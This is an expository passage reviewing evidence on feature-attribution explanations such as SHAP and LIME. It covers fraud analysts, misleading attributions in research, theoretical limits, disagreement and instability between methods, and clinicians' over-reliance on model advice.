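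Small losses can add up at this scale. If ten million people each see one message, and one message in a thousand wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the total is about 1,700 hours. That may be acceptable if the losses are spread thinly, but errors with a common cause can fall on the same people repeatedly. One fault Liu and colleagues found was that the model mixed artists who sing in different languages. A bad recommendation like this can be low-stakes for a listener, who can skip the song, but not for an artist, who could lose income if the system keeps recommending them to the wrong audience.

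### Alert queues

Shops, banks and security teams use models to flag suspicious cases for staff to check. An explanation might help staff work through these alerts faster by showing them where to look. Screening online orders is fairly low-stakes, because a mistake usually costs about as much as the order and an honest customer can often pay another way.

Early evidence was discouraging. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran two experiments with 159 participants in total for *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. In one, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly flagged people as high earners. They were right 59% of the time before seeing SHAP values and 61% afterwards, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. The students wrote that they had relied mostly on the facts of the case and the model's confidence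 score.

Students guessing incomes may not behave like professionals. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, therefore recruited three fraud analysts who already used the system under test. The analysts reviewed real orders from an online retailer, all from the range of scores where the retailer's random forest was least certain. The experiment had three stages:

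1. The analysts saw only the details of each order (200 orders).
2. They also saw the model's fraud score (200 orders).
3. They also saw an explanation of the score from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter (300 orders for each method).

TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in the average output at the splits that use it. The explanations from all three methods had the same format, a list of the six features with the largest contributions, shown in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

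Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders in a more realistic setting. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders per condition, and let analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

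Their main measure was "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose for the costs, it works out as:

(0.8 × value of honest orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

The 4 is the value of the order plus three times that value in expected future business. Blocking an honest $100 order costs the shop only $80, because some customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including fees and the further fraud it attracts. The researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly but take ten minutes per order.

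| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per order, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
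| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Details, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts a quarter faster but left them barely more accurate than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover six to nine points of accuracy, but the gain was not statistically significant. The analysts rated LIME as less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), a follow-up that simulated the analysts, suggests the same reason for LIME's weaker results, since a feature that tops nearly every list does little to separate fraud from honest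 orders.

In the 2024 experiment, the score again saved time, mainly because analysts escalated fewer orders. Adding explanations produced no significant change in dollar regret, accuracy or escalations. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. Sham explanations led to similar decisions, although analysts did notice the difference in quality. They were more confident with real explanations than with the score alone, and less confident with the shams.

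Neither experiment shows that explanations improve decisions once analysts have the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one and describe the 2021 experiment as having found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The experiments differ more clearly on the effect of seeing the score itself, which lowered analysts' accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024.

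The share of fraud in the sample affects such comparisons. If the 2021 analysts had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud instead of 50%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with order details alone and 78% to 81% with explanations, so explanations would have raised accuracy instead of lowering it. Accuracy is also a poor target when fraud is rare. Approving every order in the 2024 sample would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than any row in the table.

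The 2024 result also has limits. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. A true drop of that size would matter a great deal, but the sample is too small to tell whether there was one. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP first and the sham explanations last, so they may have learned to skip unhelpful explanations before they reached the shams. They got no feedback on their decisions, although they would at work.

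An approximate explanation was tolerable here in that it did no proven harm to decisions, but it took extra staff time. The retailer's model left roughly 34,000 orders in the uncertain range over eight weeks. An extra 16 seconds on each would add up to about 150 hours, with no measurable benefit.

In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for a screen that made the relevant details prominent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that explanations are useful only if they fit the way analysts already work. Although most alerts in a long queue may be trivial, screening them is not low-stakes, because dismissing the one real intrusion can expose a whole company.

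### Learning about the world from attributions

Researchers also use attributions to explore data. They train a model to predict an outcome, such as which customers will leave, and use SHAP to see which features matter. This is low-stakes if the result is only an idea for further study, since a bad idea leads only to one wasted analysis. But many researchers draw conclusions about the world from these explanations of a model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% did so and another 15% were ambiguous.

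Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such conclusions are safe. They simulated loan applications using a rule they had written themselves, so they knew each feature's true marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome changes when that feature changes. They then trained a neural network on 5,000 simulated applicants and checked three things for a sample of 100:

- whether each attribution had the same sign as the true effect
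- whether the attributions ranked the features in the right order
- whether the features with the largest attributions were the ones with the largest effects

SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and ranking. LIME did better on all three measures, but the researchers had switched off its default binning, and this gave it an advantage.

Much of SHAP's failure follows from its definition. For a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is

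φ = β × (x − x̄)

where β is the feature's effect, x is its value for this person and x̄ is the average value. If income helps applicants, β is positive, but anyone with a below-average income still gets a negative SHAP value. About half of all signs will therefore be "wrong" even if the model is perfect. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and SHAP gave late payments the largest positive share of his score. That is a reasonable account of why the model favoured John. It becomes false only if someone reads it as evidence that late payments help people get loans.

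SHAP gave John's marriage a negative value, even though being married slightly raised the chance of approval under the true rule. The formula can't explain this error, so the network had probably learned the wrong relationship.

Dividing each SHAP value by (x − x̄) removes the first problem. In the loan data, this raised the average correlation between the SHAP ranking and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6. Many researchers instead average the absolute SHAP values over everyone in the data. That discards the direction of each effect and mixes its strength with how much the feature varies. If one feature has twice the effect of another but a third of the spread, it will rank lower.

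Several other factors mattered in the simulations:

- More accurate models gave attributions closer to the true effects, though even a nearly perfect model did not make them reliable.
- Correlated features made the attributions worse, because a model can get the same predictions by relying on a different feature from the one in the true rule.
- With more than about 20 features, SHAP got the sign right less than half the time and LIME about half the time, even though the features were independent and the true rules were linear.
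- Simpler models gave somewhat better results than complex ones with nearly the same accuracy.
- LIME improved with more samples and a wider kernel, and when the researchers averaged 100 runs.

Ragodos and colleagues also tried their remedies on real mortgage data from Boston. They treated the coefficients of a published regression as the truth, although a regression on historical data is an uncertain standard. The remedies helped but did not correct every sign or ranking.

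Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers often should not infer facts about the data from these explanations, and should use them to propose hypotheses rather than confirm them. They cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to look for features that predict restaurant survival, then estimated the effects of those features with a causal inference method. The second step is essential because even a correctly estimated marginal effect may not be causal.

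### From a ranking to a treatment guideline

Exploratory work stops being low-stakes when someone acts on it without that second step. Some of the papers that Ragodos and colleagues reviewed based advice for policymakers directly on a SHAP ranking. The calculation is the same, but an error now affects people who had no part in the research.

A well-known medical model shows how this could happen. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a model of pneumonia risk had learned to predict a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. An accurate SHAP explanation of such a model would give asthma a negative value.

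Suppose a researcher publishes that value in a ranking of "protective factors", and a committee writing a treatment guideline takes it as a reason to send more asthma patients home. Those patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low. Hospitals might take years to notice, because doctors could easily blame each bad outcome on the patient's asthma, and a correction would not help those who had already died. To find the mistake beforehand, the committee would have to ask how doctors had treated the patients in the data, which a more faithful explanation of the model would not show.

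## How far can an explanation depart from the model?

The asthma example shows how an accurate account of a model can mislead people about medicine. An accurate calculation can also mislead them about the model itself, even when the model has only one feature.

Suppose a model has only one feature, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the background data, and the model outputs that feature's value. Because there are no other features, the feature's SHAP value is the output for the case minus the average output, which is 0.5. A case at 0.5 therefore gets a SHAP value of zero, although its output depends only on that feature.

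Now suppose the model outputs one minus the feature. The average output is still 0.5, and a case with a feature value of 0.2 has an output of 0.8, so the feature's SHAP value is +0.3, even though raising the feature would lower the output.

Both values are correct. Zero means the output equals the average, and +0.3 means it is 0.3 above the average. But people tend to read a zero as "the model ignores this feature" and a plus sign as "more of this would raise the output". Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example from a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on its measure of survival.

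Someone who knew that the second model was a straight line could work out its slope. The case lies 0.3 below the feature's average, so dividing +0.3 by −0.3 gives the correct slope, −1. Without that knowledge, the calculation is useless. Another model's output might, for example, rise from 0.6 to 0.85 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.25, then fall in a straight line to 0 as the feature reaches 1.

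| | One minus the feature | Climbs, then falls |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value at 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Effect of raising the feature slightly | output falls | output rises |

Both models have the same prediction and explanation, so someone who sees only those two numbers cannot tell which way the output will move.

### No guarantee of beating a guess

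Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for practically any question about how a model behaves near a case. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is another name for local accuracy: the attributions and the average output add up to the output for the case.
- **Linearity.** If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

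SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the case.

The theorem treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user starts with two rival claims, such as "raising this applicant's income raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score", and applies a rule to the attributions to choose between them. The rule can be as complex as she likes and can involve chance. Its specificity is the probability that she keeps the first claim when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first claim when the second is true. Each probability is calculated for the model where the rule performs worst, among the class of models she is considering.

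A perfect rule would score 1 on each. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and any other way of guessing without looking at the attributions also gives scores that add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can be sure of doing better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof generalises the table above. It starts with one model for each claim and keeps both unchanged near the case, but alters them further away, which changes their average outputs, until they have the same attribution. Any rule based on the attribution must then treat the two models alike. If it rejects the first claim with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Completeness makes this possible because it ties the attribution to an average over examples that may be far from the case. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

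The theorem applies when a feature can vary around the case and some background examples lie away from that case. The class of models must also be flexible enough to take the required shape near the case and a simple bent shape elsewhere, as neural networks of ordinary size are. Limiting how steep the model can be does not make the attributions reliable.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models, and it does not apply if the user knows that her model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance in a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. With a suitable background, the sign of the SHAP value differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 for between a quarter and a half of these models.

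The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. LIME has no such guarantee for the wider neighbourhoods people usually care about. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME and Shapley values do not reliably identify the features that matter locally in a model built from separate pieces, and that LIME's kernel width is hard to tune when there are many features.

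The experiments described earlier, in which SHAP did little better than guessing, were a check on whether ordinary training produces models that are easier to explain than the theorem allows for. They covered eight datasets: the five tables and three collections of images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset, the team trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, and took 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded two facts about the output:

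- whether it was higher, on average, above the feature's current value or below it
- whether it varied unusually much

The researchers then tried 40 cut-offs for predicting each fact from the attribution. Integrated Gradients did about as badly as SHAP, and the results were similar when they moved the features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range. Nobody had designed these networks to defeat SHAP. The classifiers among them were 80% to 100% accurate.

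The test used the raw attribution, as a typical reader would, without dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. That division had helped in the loan simulations of Ragodos and colleagues, so a more careful reader might have done better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients and LIME did better on some of the tables because the networks there were quite simple. Someone who receives only the explanation can't check it by querying the model directly, as an engineer can.

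### What an explanation rules out

The straight-line example shows that an explanation's value depends on what its reader already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues base their definition of an "informative" explanation on that idea.

A reader may start with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one case rules out the trees that give a different output for that case, and the explanation may rule out more. For a random sample of other cases, the remaining trees can produce various combinations of outputs. The explanation is informative if there is a probability above zero of drawing a sample for which it rules out a combination that the prediction alone left possible.

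An explanation meets this low standard if it rules out something about how the model treats other cases, even if it is useful to no one. Günther and colleagues proved that the common methods still fail to meet it for complex models.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on their slope | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
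| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or rules without exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and differentiable functions, if a closer counterfactual might exist | Trees of limited depth, or cases where no closer counterfactual exists |

If a model is a straight line, one output and the gradient determine it completely. But if the line has ripples so small that they barely change any output, the gradient at a given point may reflect only a ripple and so give no information about the line underneath.

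SHAP values depend on more of the model than a gradient does, but they can still leave its outputs for other cases unrestricted. They depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite number of other cases in leaves too small to contain any such inputs, then give those cases any outputs without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so with enough cases it runs out of leaves, and the SHAP values then restrict the outputs it can give.

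The positive result for trees of limited depth is weaker than it may seem. The proof relies on a sample with about as many cases as the tree could have leaves, which is roughly eight for a tree of depth three but more than a million for one of depth 20. A reader may also learn little from an explanation that meets this standard, which Günther and colleagues call a necessary condition for a good explanation but "by no means sufficient".

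The negative result is also limited, because the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. If a reader thinks wildly jagged trees are possible but unlikely, a SHAP value could still shift her beliefs about the model without ruling anything out. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future work.

Within those limits, the negative results are robust. They assume an honest provider and exact values, and they hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting a thousand SHAP explanations doesn't help. They even apply to models that add up one curve per feature, where each SHAP value equals the height of the feature's curve above its average. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, the exact height at one point implies nothing about the height next to it. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* similarly argues that, for some models, exact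 SHAP values mislead people about which features have more influence.

This is why Günther and colleagues worry more about safety-critical and legal uses than about debugging. A doctor might use the SHAP value for blood pressure to predict what would happen if treatment lowered it. That prediction is about a different input, and the explanation may place no limit on what the model outputs there. They propose giving the recipient extra information about the model, such as a guarantee that the tree is shallow or that the gradient is stable around the case.

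### A test against known importances

Measuring how far explanations go wrong in practice requires a model whose workings are known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves for single features and pairs of features, so anyone can read each feature's importance directly from the model. They trained it on a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then treated it as a black box, applied LIME and KernelSHAP, and compared each tool's ranking of the features with the true ranking.

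They scored each ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

| Method | τ | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at its plateau | about 0.626 | 81% |

KernelSHAP kept improving with more samples, but LIME levelled off. The paper reports an overlap of 0.45 between LIME's ten strongest features and the true ten, and describes this as getting roughly half of them wrong. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so 0.45 means about six of the ten were correct. LIME therefore missed about four of the ten strongest predictors of a heart attack, which is still a serious error.

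These overall importances combine the explanations for many people, so the audit does not measure the error in any one person's explanation. Combining explanations normally cancels out random errors, so the fact that LIME stopped improving suggests a systematic difference. Part of that difference may come from the importance score used for comparison. The usual score for such a model is the average size of a feature's contribution to the output, which is close to what SHAP measures. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, so LIME could rank a feature that varies little between people too high, however many samples it took.

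A user of LIME would still get the wrong list. Most users also have no true ranking to check it against, so they compare one method with another.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the numbers differed, since nearly all of them knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

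To find out how common this is, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation explains little of what they found.

In one comparison, six explanation methods each ranked the seven features that a neural network used to make predictions about criminal defendants. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse for credit data with 20 features, and worse again for news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the articles had the same position in both lists.

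On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work with patches, shared about 95% of their top patches. Two of the gradient methods, which work with individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For example, the model that outputs one minus its feature has a gradient of −1 and a SHAP value of +0.3 when the feature is 0.2. The two explanations of the bankruptcy could also both have been correct. But the interviewee was using the sign to decide whether to trust the model, and at least one explanation was misleading for that purpose.

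In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient×Input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had come out, and almost as many concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Judging explanations by intuition is risky, because an explanation is most valuable when the model does something its users don't expect.

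Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of 14 people. Still, the finding is plausible, because they had no accepted procedure to follow.

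All these disagreements concern one fixed model. Predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models give different outputs for the same person, is a separate problem that matters mainly to people who want to challenge a decision. Günther and colleagues note that whoever supplies the model can also manipulate its explanations.

### Running LIME twice

LIME may also give a different explanation on a second run with the same case and model, because its altered copies are random. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method.

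Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) showed in *S-LIME* that LIME can explain the same case differently each time it is run. They ran it 100 times on one case, using a random forest trained on breast-cancer data, with 1,000 altered copies and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. A single run could therefore include up to two features that another run might leave out.

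Much of the variation comes from how LIME selects features in this setting. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with what the explanation has not yet accounted for. If two features are nearly tied, the choice between them depends on which random sample was drawn, and it affects every later choice. Zhou and colleagues propose a statistical test at each step. If the leading feature's advantage could easily be due to chance, their version of LIME draws more copies and starts again. Halving the gap between two features quadruples the number of copies needed. No number is enough to separate features that are truly tied, so the procedure needs an upper limit.

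LIME's results are much steadier in other settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from census data, using 5,000 copies per explanation and keeping all 12 features, so there was no selection step. The median rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, against 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features were usually the same. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures. Agreement between the rankings of the ten strongest patches averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

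The breast-cancer result is thus close to a bad case, because LIME took few samples and the shortlist includes only some of a group of nearly tied features. A user can detect this instability by running LIME several times and reduce it by taking more samples. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeat the same explanation but doesn't make that explanation more accurate.

An explanation can be stable across runs and still fit the model badly. In Patel's experiment, repeating a run would have produced much the same explanation. Without binning, however, LIME's linear fit typically reproduced only about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs around a case, and for one explanation in five it reproduced less than half. With LIME's default binning switched on, the typical figure was 62%.

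KernelSHAP gave similar results from run to run but was sensitive to how Patel prepared the data. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three broad bands, so that everyone under about 41 counted as 29. This changed the model's yes-or-no prediction for only 5.8% of people and hardly affected its overall accuracy. But for 94% of people, the SHAP value for age changed by more than run-to-run variation could plausibly explain, even though the prediction stayed the same. The median shift was about 5% of the total attribution.

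Some of that movement is legitimate, because banding changes the ages the model receives and therefore its exact output. The top three features stayed the same, so a reader who wanted only a shortlist would have noticed no difference. But someone who used the numbers to argue that age mattered "a lot" or "a little" would have been relying partly on a technical choice that data teams rarely record with the explanation.

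### Asking the wrong question

Defenders of these tools accept many of the individual findings but disagree that people should stop using the tools. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), an essay by a data scientist who has written a book on SHAP, objects to "explainability perfectionism". The writer once got a shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but still thinks toasters are worth having. Similarly, a paper that constructs a misleading explanation does not show that the method does more harm than good.

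The essay also points out that SHAP gives sensible results where people can check them. Plotting the SHAP values against a feature reproduces the slope of a linear model and the curve of an additive one, so the values are not arbitrary. But people can read those models without SHAP. Models with many interactions are harder to interpret, as the essay acknowledges. The writer has found that different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, but most of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues reported the opposite.

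Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make the defence more precise in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard an explanation as a statistic, a few numbers that summarise a complicated object, and compare it to the p-value. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Scientists often misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. The p-value they misread is still a correct measure of the first probability, even though they wanted to know the second.

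Many of the failures above fit this description. The SHAP value of +0.3 correctly measures how far this output is above the average, and is wrong only if read as a prediction of what happens when the feature rises. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the second kind of question in their experiments, and they draw a similar lesson, that users should decide exactly what they want to know and then choose a method that measures it. LIME may also have scored poorly in the heart-attack audit partly because it doesn't measure what the audit was meant to detect.

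The defence does not cover cases where LIME gives different answers on two runs, because the question has not changed. The result on deep trees does not depend on a badly chosen question either, since it concerns whether a SHAP explanation rules out anything about the model's other outputs. Bordt and von Luxburg, who also worked on the paper on deep trees, view explanations as statistics, but they argue that a statistic is safe to use only if it has a clear link to something people want to know. Counterfactuals and anchors meet that condition, but most feature attributions do not, because they all claim to measure which features are "important" and yet give very different answers.

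A company could partly meet this objection by stating what each number measures. It could replace "income: +0.3" with a statement that income accounts for 0.3 of the difference between this score and the average score, and that this does not show what a higher income would do. This would be accurate, but many people who receive explanations want to know what a higher income would do.

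## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

A doctor who receives a model's advice with an explanation usually wants to know whether the advice about her patient is right, rather than to study the model. The explanation could help if it showed that the model had relied on something irrelevant, because she could then overrule it. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations and decisions, but most did not measure whether people use explanations this way.

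Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

- liking the explanation, meaning that people find it clear or useful
- trusting the model, which is an attitude
- following the model's advice, which is a behaviour
- deciding correctly

People can do any of the first three without the fourth. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, clinicians who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP charts, and many felt the charts matched their experience. One also admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

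*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how explanations affect doctors' acceptance of a model's advice. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations made decisions about written cases, before and after seeing the advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Doctors accepted it most readily when it came with the clinical interpretation. The study also measured trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the decisions were correct, so the higher acceptance could mean better decisions or more errors adopted from the model.

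In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate from ultrasound images how many days old a pregnancy was. The clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages: alone, with the model's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted every estimate.

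The model reaches its estimate by comparing parts of an image with parts of its training images, and the explanations show those parts. Because these explanations aren't post-hoc, the small effect can't be due to a poor approximation of the model, as it might be with LIME or SHAP.

The explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how often they agreed with it. Individual reactions varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of estimates to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The study had ten participants doing an unfamiliar task (sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its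 age by eye), so it is better evidence that reactions vary than that explanations don't work.

### Why the wrong cases matter most

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and people's average accuracy is a poor measure of it. Someone who accepts every output of a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time and catch none of its mistakes. If an explanation only leads people to agree with the model more often, their accuracy will rise whenever the model is more accurate than they are. To find out whether the explanation also helps people judge the advice, researchers have to look at the cases where the model is wrong, which are also a large part of the reason for having a person make the final decision.

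The simplest measure is how often people accept the model's wrong outputs. It works badly for yes/no questions because there is only one wrong answer, so people who make their own mistake match the model even if they didn't rely on it. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer first without the model, then count how often those who were right switch to the model's wrong answer after seeing it.

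Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

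People also make the opposite error and reject good advice. When shown explanations, the clinicians in the ultrasound study ignored a better estimate more than twice as often as they adopted a worse one. An explanation that only made people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance but lead them to reject more good advice.

### A model that read age from the bones

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

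The clinicians first judged two patients without a model, and were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then judged three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers had randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

| Model and information shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
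|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, which was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to +7.2). Explanations could still recover more than half of the loss, but they are very unlikely to recover all of it. With the standard model, adding explanations gave a 1.5-point advantage, which is also well within the margin of error.

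The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

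This was a favourable case for explanation because the fault was gross and the heatmap highlighted it. But a heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice the bright collarbones, realise that nothing there could indicate pneumonia, and consider the discrepancy serious enough to overrule the model. The people who rated dog classifiers for Adebayo and colleagues often noticed odd maps but recommended the model anyway.

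### Doctors and lay people judging skin

In a larger set of experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation and separated cases where the model's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The work first appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

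In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model's advice was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Every participant saw the model's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

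| Information shown | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong, which is consistent with explanations simply making people follow the advice more. If explanations had helped people judge the advice, the losses in the third column would have shrunk. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but when the model was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than predictions alone.

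The written explanations did best overall only because the model was right for ten images in twelve. With a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would have done worse than predictions alone, assuming people responded the same way.

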